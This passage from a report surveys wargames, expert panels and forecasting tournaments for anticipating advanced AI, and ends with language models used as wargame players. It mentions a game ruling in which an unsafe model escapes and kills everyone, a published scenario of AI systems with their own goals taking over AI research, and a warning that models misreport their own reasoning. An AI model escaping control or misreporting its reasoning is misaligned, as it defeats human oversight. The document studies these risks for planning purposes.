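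The moderator can also influence players during the game. In Paris, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. When no team spent anything on safety research, he told them that a catastrophe was only a matter of time and that they would do better to cooperate. The teams kept racing, and one deployed a model without knowing whether it was safe. The model escaped and killed everyone with nanotechnology. The players made reckless choices, but the moderator decided that those choices would lead to extinction rather than a lesser harm, such as a costly recall.

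The designers readily admit that the game is a flawed way to predict the future, according to TIME. Gruetzemacher said he wanted players to leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". Avin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that fast progress in AI was "in no way certain". They had assumed it partly because role-play is most useful for large and uncertain changes, and partly because it makes a better game. They also could not realistically simulate the politics of 2050 or 2100. They say they point out this bias towards fast progress in the discussion after every game, when players can also object to the facilitator's rulings.

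Their second reply is that the assumption proved more accurate than their own forecasts. The designers deliberately made progress in the technology tree faster than they expected, and by 2024 they thought the faster version had been closer to reality. This counts in their favour, but it is their own judgement, and they do not publish a dated comparison between the tree and actual systems. It also supports only the assumption about speed, not the separate belief behind the dice roll that can end in extinction.

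The facilitators report that playing could greatly change people's beliefs and made transformative AI seem possible to them. They call this an impression, which a separate study will measure with surveys and interviews. If they are right, some players leave more convinced that AI could transform society within about ten years, although they played through a tree designed to make that happen. The discussion afterwards helps with this problem but may not solve it, because a warning about the bias may have less effect on players than four hours of play.

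Some of the study's results came from the players rather than the rules. Players often resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future, although the designers consider this plausible and compare such a company to the East India Company. Players also preached openness while cheating in secret, which the rules allowed and rewarded but did not require. To separate the players' behaviour from the effect of the rules, organisers could change one rule at a time, for example by making safety easy or progress slow, and see which patterns remain. The authors would like other teams to build such games so that researchers can compare the results.

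### NATO's technology cards

NATO's Disruptive Technology Assessment Game is narrower, and players can see its assumptions more easily. They judge whether a given system, if it existed, would change a military plan. Armed forces need to know this early because buying ships and aircraft means looking at least 10 to 15 years ahead. Adlakha-Hutcheon reports that NATO's science organisation uses the game to identify emerging or disruptive technologies.

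The game begins with "Ideas of Systems" cards, each describing a possible future system. Scientists may write the cards in a separate session. *2010 Methodology for Assessing Disruptions (MAD) Game Part 1, December 2012* (2012) records that in October 2010, Canadian defence scientists and members of the armed forces produced 47 cards in two days in Ottawa. They brainstormed and then criticised one another's proposals. The organisers planned to test the cards in a series of wargames the following January.

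*Concept Development Assessment Games*, a presentation about the family of games that includes NATO's, describes the second stage. A Blue team represents one's own side and a Red team the adversary, and both include military planners and technical experts. Each team receives the cards and a planning task within a scripted scenario. The teams then confront each other before a board, which discusses the plans while analysts collect data. *Table Top Assessment Games*, an article in a Romanian military journal, recommends such games as a risk-free way to find gaps in a plan.

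Suppose a card describes a swarm of underwater drones that autonomously choose which ship to follow. Blue uses the swarm to watch a strait with two frigates instead of six. Red responds with cheap decoys that sound like warships. The board may conclude that the swarm is worth having only if it can recognise decoys, which gives a research agency a specific problem to work on.

Every player accepts for the length of the game that the swarm works as the card describes. This is as much an assumption as anything in Intelligence Rising, but it is written on the card, where anyone can challenge it. The result is explicitly conditional on it, and nobody has to decide when the swarm will arrive or how an arms race would lead to it. But the game can only assess systems that somebody has already thought of. AGI would also be hard to put on a card, because a machine that plans better than officers would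 change how both teams plan as well as what equipment they have.

The results can reach defence planners directly. The Nordic countries ran their own version, the NordTech games. For *Emerging technology concepts and defence planning in the Nordic countries*, a team from their defence cooperation body selected the 11 cards with the greatest overall impact in play and assessed what each would mean for the countries' planning. A ministry can use such a list more easily than a story about the end of the world, though the list does not show how likely any of the 11 systems is.

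### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project is a non-profit group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In its tabletop exercise, as in Intelligence Rising, governments and companies compete over advanced AI. Intelligence Rising uses a dice roll to decide whether an AI is safe, but the AI systems in this exercise have goals of their own, so someone must decide what those goals are and how the systems would pursue them.

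The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, with one ending in a race and another in a slowdown. According to a teaching guide to the scenario, roughly 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people helped to shape it, and its writers call it a "best guess". Trying out a scenario on players is a good way to find steps in it that no president or chief executive would take. But because the same people wrote the scenario and run the exercise, treating the two as separate reasons to expect a fast and dangerous race counts the group's beliefs twice.

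The exercise has also been useful for trying different assumptions. In one version, the American government is more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect, and it leads an international agreement to pause. If players still ended up in a race, a careless White House could not fully explain it. Because the players change from one game to the next, the organisers would need to run each version several times to tell whether the different start affected the outcome.

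### Which governments have played

Serving officers and defence scientists have taken part in the NATO family of games. Besides the Canadian and Nordic games, HCSS's *Michel Rademaker will lead a Disruptive Technology Assessment Game in Madrid* (2011) announced a four-day NATO game for technicians, analysts and officers from eight NATO and partner countries. These games covered military technology in general, so they don't show that any of these governments has played through a transition to AGI.

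The Futures study's breakdown of the 38 groups that arranged their own game of Intelligence Rising includes no government, though it lists three groups only as "other". The rest included four AI companies, two insurers, seven think tanks or charities and many groups of students. The twelve players in Paris included former officials. In March 2025, Gruetzemacher told Axios he would still like to bring the game to Washington, particularly to the Trump administration. No government seems to have published an account of playing the AI Futures exercise either, though individual officials may have played it privately.

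The Biden White House did organise something similar. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, told TIME that he began scenario planning for AGI in 2022. Officials met in the Situation Room and tried to anticipate what the United States and China would do, "playing them against each other" under different circumstances. They came from the departments of defence, state, energy and commerce, the White House science office and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended, so outsiders cannot check whether officials with real responsibilities raced as readily as the players in Paris.

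## Expert panels and scored forecasts

The Paris game ended with an escaped AI killing everyone, but the players could not learn from it how likely such an ending was. A minister dividing money between AI safety and submarines would like at least a rough idea of the odds. In expert panels and forecasting tournaments, participants are asked to estimate them directly.

Forecasting tournaments use only questions that events will settle by a stated date, so anyone can check the answers. Expert panels may also give answers that no one can check, such as ratings of treaties that do not exist yet.

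### Delphi and IDEA, step by step

In a Delphi study, the organiser recruits a panel and sends every member the same questions, which they answer separately and anonymously. The organiser then returns a summary, typically the median, the spread, and the reasons behind the answers furthest from the median. Members can then revise their answers. The organiser repeats the cycle until the answers stop changing or the planned rounds are over. Every member's final answer usually counts equally.

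Suppose a ministry asks three people how likely it is that some navy will put an AI system, instead of an officer, in command of a warship by the end of 2035. A retired captain says 10 per cent, a naval lawyer 20 per cent and a robotics engineer 60 per cent. In the second round, all three read that the median is 20 per cent, that one unnamed member expects shipyards to build vessels with no room for a crew, and that another thinks maritime law assumes every ship has a master. The captain can now move towards the engineer's figure without openly backing down to a civilian.

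The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a more recent relative of Delphi that lets the experts talk to each other. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes five steps. The organiser recruits a diverse group. Each expert investigates the problem alone and submits a private first estimate. The organiser then shows everyone the combined estimates. A facilitator leads a discussion, after which the experts submit a second, anonymous estimate. The organiser combines these second estimates into the final answer.

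In some uses, the experts give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* recommends such intervals to reduce overconfidence. The engineer might first put the chance between 25 and 80 per cent, and then find that her best estimate is nearer 50 than 60.

The discussion helps most when people have understood the question differently. The captain and the engineer may give different forecasts only because the captain took "warship" to mean a frigate in combat, while the engineer counted a small patrol boat on trials. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to choose emerging issues, asked participants to agree on the meaning of terms but not on scores. It kept scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort them.

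### Accuracy and agreement

Research on these methods is encouraging, though most of it comes from other fields. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants with varying expertise to eight groups, asked them for estimates of 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, and then observed the outcomes. They conclude that IDEA can improve the quality of judgements even when the experts take part remotely. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites research in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate, and early studies in which IDEA performed well against prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes.

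*Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* adds that IDEA groups have accurately predicted which scientific findings other researchers would be able to replicate. Some of its evidence comes from the protocol's developers, who have also used IDEA in intelligence analysis and biosecurity. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports that confident individuals are no more accurate on average than hesitant ones. This gives ministers good reason to consult a group before following their most confident adviser.

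Reef scientists have watched reefs for decades, and people who judge replications have seen many studies fail. AI experts have no comparable experience, so the results support using a careful procedure with them but do not show how accurate their judgments will be.

A panel can agree for bad reasons, though organisers often present agreement as a sign of success. Suppose the engineer lowers her estimate from 60 to 25 per cent in the second round. If she did so because she learned of a rule from the lawyer's comment, the panel has gained information. If she was only uncomfortable at being so far from the median, the panel's forecast no longer reflects what she knows about shipyards. The final spread of estimates is the same in both cases. The music and voting experiments described earlier showed how easily seeing other people's choices sways opinion.

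Experts may also agree from the start because they have all read the same reports, and further rounds will not expose a shared error. If the organiser ends the study only when the panel agrees, the study will end in agreement whether or not the panel is right. To judge how much weight the agreement deserves, readers need the first-round answers and the reasons people gave for changing them.

### A panel on governing AGI

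The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, used a version of Delphi to study how the world might govern AGI. It first asked 55 experts 22 questions. Its *Future AI* (2026) lists the Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from AI, as funders of that phase. A larger panel then considered possible rules and institutions.

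The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that this second phase did not have the separate rounds of a classic Delphi. Participants could return to the website as often as they liked between 15 November and 31 December 2023, read one another's comments and edit their own answers. In the invitation, The Millennium Project promised not to connect names with answers and told people to answer only the questions they felt comfortable with. Of the 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, 229 answered at least one question.

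They rated five models of global governance:

| Model | Share rating it high or very high for effectiveness |
|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and other groups, working with specialised AI systems | 51% |
| A UN agency for AGI that leaves some tasks to existing agencies | 47% |
| AGI that emerges from many developers and that nobody owns | 45% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few centres under international supervision | 42% |
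| A UN agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI | 41% |

A government cannot use these results to pick the best model. The Project recruited the 229 panelists through its own branches and contacts, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six points on each percentage. Almost equal shares of the panel thought the third and fourth models would work, though the two are close to opposites. The percentages also measure how many people were optimistic about a model, not the model's chance of working.

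The questions limited the answers much as the Navy's had in 2017. One asked which features to include in a UN agency for AGI, so a respondent who wanted no such agency could only object in the comments. Seventy per cent of respondents gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to the most popular feature, a way for people and automatic systems to switch off an AGI that breaks its operating rules. One respondent pointed out in a comment that somebody could trigger the switch by mistake or an attacker could use it. An official drafting a rule would probably learn more from that comment than from the rating.

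According to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, the Project's Delphi study led the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly to ask the Project's head, Jerome Glenn, to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. The panel included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who took part in a personal capacity. The Council consists of former presidents of the Assembly and cannot commit any member state. The Delphi put a subject and some proposals on the Council's agenda, but nobody will ever be able to score its answers as right or wrong.

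### Scoring a forecast

A scored forecast needs a question that resolves, meaning that an agreed source can confirm by a fixed date whether the event occurred. "Will AI transform naval warfare?" does not resolve. The ministry's question about a warship without an officer might resolve if the organisers define "warship" and specify whose announcement they will accept.

The usual measure is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome:

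Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Brier's original formula adds the errors for both outcomes, which doubles these numbers, so scores from different tournaments are directly comparable only if they use the same formula.

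A forecaster cannot improve her expected score by reporting a probability she doesn't believe. If she believes the chance of an event is 20 per cent and says so, she expects a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, where lower is better. If she says 0 to sound decisive, she expects 0.20, and if she says 50 per cent to be safe, she expects 0.25. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

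The ministry still needs one number from its three advisers. The mean of 10, 20 and 60 per cent is 30 per cent. The median is 20. Another method converts each probability to odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not, which gives 1/9, 1/4 and 3/2. The geometric mean of the odds is the cube root of their product:

(1/9 × 1/4 × 3/2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.347

Converting these odds back to a probability gives 0.347/1.347, or about 26 per cent. The result is lower than the mean because odds give more weight to forecasts near 0 or 100 per cent. Lowering a forecast from 10 to 1 per cent divides its odds by eleven but hardly changes the mean.

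| | Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Lawyer | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Engineer | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Average of the three scores | | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Median forecast | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mean forecast | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 26% | 0.55 | 0.07 |

The mean forecast scores about 0.05 better than the average adviser whichever way the question resolves, because the gain always equals the variance of the individual forecasts. The group can still be wrong. If a navy does hand over a warship, the mean forecast scores 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would score. The ministry would then have done better to listen to the engineer alone, but it could not have known that in advance.

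Neither method of combining forecasts is always best. Here the mean has the better expected score if the true chance is above about 28 per cent, and the geometric mean of odds does if it is below. Only a long record on similar questions can show which method suits a particular group, or whether the engineer was perceptive or lucky.

### Forecasting inside government

The American intelligence agencies obtained such a record through the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for them. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA ran a tournament in which research teams competed to forecast world events. The team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won, partly by identifying "superforecasters", people who consistently forecast more accurately than their peers.

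*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) notes that superforecasters are only about 1.5 per cent of a group of volunteers who already liked forecasting. In forecasting tournaments, their combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.146, a quarter lower than the 0.195 of regular forecasters. However, experts carefully write tournament questions to be unambiguous, and the problems ministers face are seldom so clearly defined.

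These results did not change how the agencies normally work. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, complained that intelligence analysis looked much as it had for decades, in a report published while the National Intelligence Council was preparing another trial. The report blamed bureaucratic obstacles for the failure of earlier attempts to make crowd forecasting permanent. The proposals in the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* suggest what those attempts lacked, including training for senior officials in interpreting probabilities, a simple way for policymakers to request a forecast, and reviews of whether forecasts had influenced decisions.

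Alongside these efforts, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology started a public forecasting platform called Foretell. In 2022 it became INFER, which the University of Maryland's intelligence laboratory and the company Cultivate Labs ran with initial funding from Open Philanthropy. RAND took it over in 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

The heading question on its *Artificial Intelligence* page was whether America's advantage in AI would grow or diminish. This was too vague to score, so forecasters answered narrower questions under it. The page's rankings could be misleading, because one bold guess that comes true can put a beginner ahead of someone with a long and good record. In a list from late 2024, seven of the ten top-ranked forecasters on AI had answered only one question, whereas the leader had answered 21.

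The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) describes forecasts requested by RAND researchers and an unnamed US government body. The researchers asked the crowd about China's ability to make advanced lithography tools, the machines that print the circuits on AI chips. They wanted to know how American export controls were affecting China's strategy, and compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's own analysts. The government body requested forecasts on a range of security questions, including some on China's AI technology. A selected group of 50 "pro" forecasters did consistently better than the crowd throughout the year.

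The Initiative describes most of these uses as plans. For example, it says the lithography forecasts "will help inform" proposals. It does not report any decision that a forecast changed. RAND has since closed the platform, whose archive records 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 298 scored questions, so anyone can study the crowd's accuracy. A record of how officials used the forecasts would be harder to assemble, because some officials would have to explain why they ignored a forecast.

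The British government opened Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform inside the civil service, in April 2020 to improve intelligence analysis. A year later, The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported that the platform had 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries, about 200 of whom regularly took part each month. They could choose from 30 to 40 questions at any time, such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date, and could use only public information. The site ranked forecasters by accuracy, so a junior official could rank above an ambassador.

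INFER (2023) announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar, the British platform run by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, would ask their forecasters the same questions about AI, biofuels and the future of the internet. Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters by then. Comparing the two groups' forecasts could have shown whether officials and outsiders see technology differently, but the organisers do not appear to have published the results.

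The British government was still interested in crowd forecasting in August 2024, when the Cabinet Office (2024) published a notice seeking a company to supply and manage a platform for "high priority questions". It is unclear from the notice whether the platform would replace Cosmic Bazaar.

Perry World House treats Cosmic Bazaar as proof that an intelligence service can make forecasting part of its routine. The evidence is that officials kept taking part, which the earlier American attempts did not achieve, but this does not show that ministers acted on the forecasts. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends a modest role for forecasting, as an addition to established methods such as scenario planning.

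### What forecasters expected of AI

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on tests of ability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021 with professional superforecasters. They predicted how well models would do on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Models improved much faster than they expected. In a follow-up contest about 2023, the forecasters again expected too little progress, and AI experts underestimated it even more.

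Results on a broader set of questions are less discouraging. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, reviewed its own AI forecasts after critics claimed that they were close to chance. The Brier score on yes-or-no questions was 0.207. How good that is depends on the questions. Someone who knows only that 30 per cent of the events in a set happen, and answers 30 per cent every time, will score 0.21. But Metaculus reports that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines, and that forecasters did better on questions about quantities.

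The largest test so far comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament held from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The participants were specialists in threats to humanity, such as AI and pandemics, and superforecasters with good records on short-term questions. They had to explain their forecasts and try to persuade one another.

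By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the progress that AI actually made:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
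| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecast of 2.3 per cent for something that then happens has a Brier score of 0.95, almost the worst possible. But the four failures are not independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models raised all four results, and anyone who failed to predict it would be wrong on all four.

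In this tournament, the specialists were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports the opposite for Steinhardt's contests. Across all the resolved questions in the specialists' fields, the two groups were about equally accurate. A ministry therefore can't adopt a simple rule about which group to trust.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the specialists' median forecast for that year was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. This makes it less likely that they underestimated AI because they distrust claims about technology in general.

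Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but their members did not individually beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly. A no-change rule would have been useless on the AI tests, where the change was what mattered. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but did not clearly beat extending the trend.

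*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about long-run dangers, especially from AI. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much, although the organisers rewarded good arguments. A Delphi exercise that waited for consensus might have taken a long time, or produced an agreement that hid this disagreement, which was the most important result.

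### The panel of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Institute began monthly surveys of a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in an early report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI laboratories were warning of. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a ministry would see if it read only the median forecast.

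In late 2025, the panel's median expert forecast that the best AI would solve 14 per cent of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent shortly after the survey closed. It concludes that the median expert appears to be "substantially underestimating" progress.

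A reader's comment on the article explains why the miss may look larger than it was. The score came from only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. Before GPT-5.2, the best four models had each solved one problem, or three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than their combined total. The experts were wrong about the number, but one result on 15 problems is too little evidence to tell how much they misjudge progress in general.

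Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, when the panel forecast the longest software tasks that an AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The research organisation METR measures the length of a task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of an Anthropic model. The record had doubled in less than three weeks, while the experts had expected it to double roughly every seven months.

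One new model can jump ahead of a trend that later slows, and the experts' figure for December had not yet been exceeded. But the error is in the usual direction, and the panel has started to adjust. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040. On average, experts now give a 35 per cent chance that the effect will be at least comparable to agriculture's, which would make AI transformative by any reasonable definition.

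Their forecast for AGI looks slower, partly because the definition is demanding. The system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of their labour. The median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they do, an even chance that they will agree by 2050. Multiplying these median estimates gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. News reports are likely to omit the condition and say that "experts expect AGI in 2050".

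The panel's underestimates give planners a good reason to prepare for earlier dates than the median, but they don't show how much earlier to move all the panel's dates. The underestimates concern tests, and a model may pass a test years before an employer can rely on it for the same kind of work. Experts who underestimated progress on MATH could therefore still be right about 2050.

### From near questions to distant ones

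Most of the questions resolved so far were short-term and had clear answers. The questions that matter most to governments are often about rare events, distant dates or poorly defined ideas, and a good Brier score is much weaker evidence of accuracy on those.

The scoring formula barely separates forecasts of a rare event if the event doesn't happen. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe next year and another gives 0.1 per cent. If nothing happens, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001, a tiny difference even though the first forecaster thinks a catastrophe ten times as likely. On an ordinary question about an event that doesn't occur, the gap between the scores for answers of 30 and 31 per cent is about 60 times as large. Tournament rankings therefore depend almost entirely on other questions. Forecasts of human extinction also couldn't be scored if it happened.

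The 2022 tournament's organisers hoped that accuracy on the first 38 questions would show whose long-term views deserved more trust, but they found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about risk in 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants were not systematically more or less worried about AI than the others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, so accuracy on short-run questions could hardly separate them from less worried participants.

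When an event is ill-defined, the organisers have to appoint someone to judge whether it has happened. One question in the 2022 tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and specialists 9 per cent. The standing panel lets a majority of its own members decide. Both questions can be settled this way, but forecasters have to predict what certain people will say as well as what machines will do.

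This can mislead the organisers themselves. In 2025 they described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later say each description best matched events. The average expert answered 23 per cent for rapid progress, which the report at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* criticised the question. The Institute then reworded the result to match the question, as a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) noted.

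The difference matters because the same 23 per cent can mean two things. The experts may see a 23 per cent chance that progress will be so rapid that the whole panel recognises it. Or they may be certain that 23 per cent of the panel will call progress rapid whatever happens, which would leave no chance of a majority doing so.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had made many of these objections themselves in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They admit that forecasting tournaments suit existential risks badly because feedback is slow and the questions that resolve soon may not be relevant. They propose linking the distant question to a cluster of short-term indicators. For a scenario in which AI disrupts office work by 2040, experts in 2015 proposed three early signs. They looked for signs strongly related to the outcome but only weakly related to one another, so that each added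 information. Planners choose signposts for a scenario in a similar way.

Karger and colleagues also propose "reciprocal scoring", in which organisers divide accurate forecasters into teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer. The teams learn within days how close they were, even if the question concerns 2050. Karger and colleagues argue that each team does best by working out what a thoughtful person would conclude, as long as the teams cannot collude or score well with lazy guesses. They call the result a "silver standard", weaker than comparing forecasts with actual events.

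Reciprocal scoring can show that a team reasons as other good forecasters do, which helps remove careless errors. But teams that share a mistaken assumption can still predict each other accurately. In the 2022 tournament, both groups would have scored well by correctly guessing that the other expected slow progress in mathematics. Forecasts about indicators are more promising because events can contradict them, although someone still has to judge how strongly each indicator bears on the distant outcome.

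For example, suppose two analysts both give a 10 per cent chance that AI will transform the economy by 2040. They agree to watch whether an AI can do a month of research alone by 2028. The first thinks this has a 60 per cent chance of happening if the transformation is coming and a 20 per cent chance if it is not. If it happens, her estimate should rise to (0.1 × 0.6)/(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 25 per cent. The second agrees about the 60 per cent but thinks the chance would be 50 per cent even without a transformation, so his estimate should rise only to about 12 per cent. Their estimates would then differ, even though they started out the same and the indicator resolved beyond doubt.

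METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute because experts disagree about what measurements of AI's ability to do AI research imply. Some expect that automating this research would transform the economy, and others doubt that the effect would be so large. More precise measurements won't settle this unless the two sides first write down how much each possible result would change their views. If they do, later events can at least show which side better judged how near-term results bear on long-term questions.

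Karger and colleagues expect the most useful people to be those who revise their views quickly and help officials make small adjustments in time. They do not claim to see far into the future, but they think the method could be worth its cost even if it worked only one to five years ahead. Many decisions about AI policy fall within that period, whereas a navy has to plan orders for warships much further ahead.

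## Language models as players and forecasters

Every method described so far needs people, and senior officials are the hardest to recruit. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising took almost four years. A language model can play at any hour and restart the game as often as its operator likes. League and Dawson (2026) write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that AI players allow hundreds of runs in hours, compared with dozens over months for human players. With that many runs, an agency could change one detail of a crisis and see what difference it made. Peters (2026), in the Heritage Foundation commentary *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the US Department of War to use language models to understand how crises escalate.

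An agency could use a model as an adviser or opponent to human players, as a replacement for every participant including the facilitator, or to answer forecasting questions. Each use needs different evidence. An adviser may be worth having if it suggests an option that the human players missed, even if no official would behave as it does. A model that replaces officials has to choose as they would, while a forecaster only has to be accurate.

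### Snow Globe

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, built Snow Globe, a system for wargames in which players describe their moves in their own words. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) explains how it works. Each simulated player has a persona, a written description of its outlook. On every turn, the software sends a language model this persona, the record of the game so far and a question about what the player would do. Players can also form a team, whose leader combines their answers into one.

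The model also acts as facilitator, a role the designers call "control". It receives all the plans and writes an account of what happens next. If one leader sends frigates through a disputed strait and another tells fishermen to block it, the control determines whether the vessels collide. Adding the instruction "Include unexpected consequences" is enough to produce events that no player ordered, such as riots. The control sometimes repeats itself or invents plans that players never made. Hogan and Brennen accept some invention because an adjudicator in open-ended play has to make things up. But the control's rulings are not based on a table of effects, and League and Dawson warn that models can misreport their own reasoning, so asking the control to explain a ruling may not help.

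People can take any of these roles through a web page. In-Q-Tel and the CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation used this feature to study how intelligence officers might work with AI assistants. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a play-test and then a full game in April 2025 with six human players.

The play-test used Mistral 7B, a model small enough to run on the team's own computers. Some players treated it as a search engine and became frustrated when it could not tell them about current events. The team had asked players beforehand what they wanted and built each a personal assistant, but the assistants behaved much alike. Mistral also tended to recommend negotiation, even when its persona called for something else.

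For the April game, the team switched to the larger GPT-4o, wrote a user guide and offered six fixed personas: a pacifist, an aggressor, a tactician, a strategist, one that gave detailed plans and one that stressed overall goals. The players used them to work out a response to a crisis between countries with invented names. This time the personas gave distinct advice. But long answers put players off, and only the player with the most AI experience asked an assistant for its sources.

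Everyone who answered a survey afterwards agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", though Brennan and colleagues do not report checking its answers. Three-quarters said it had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Three-quarters of six is not a whole number, so probably only four of the six players responded. Nobody played without an assistant, so the game cannot show whether the assistants improved the players' advice. It did give officers a cheap, unclassified way to try such tools.

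The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the Centre's first AI-enabled wargame experiment, held in November 2025 to test whether people and AI could work together in its exercises. In the same month, a research institute at George Mason University ran a game with NATO defence attachés to study AI as an opponent. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) explains that such an opponent should model a state's aims, its institutions and the thresholds at which it would escalate. If the thresholds are wrong, officers will practise against an opponent that behaves differently from the real state. Human players can make the same mistake, as the Europeans and Americans who played China in Intelligence Rising may have done.

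### The same crisis for experts and models

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, tested whether language models could stand in for officials by giving the same game to models and to 214 national security experts, divided into 48 teams. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats crowd an American carrier group near Taiwan, and each team advises the president on whether and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the team advises on what to do next. The two decisions involved 21 possible actions in all. To simulate a team, one model wrote out a discussion among six players and then chose. The researchers used three OpenAI models, all now old, and ran 80 games for each set-up.

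GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. Some of the differences favoured restraint. All three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon do the targeting.

The discussions were less convincing than the choices. Simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the models that players must reach agreement by arguing. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the results. The length of the simulated discussion did change how aggressive the choices were, but few officials reading a report would think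 to ask about it.

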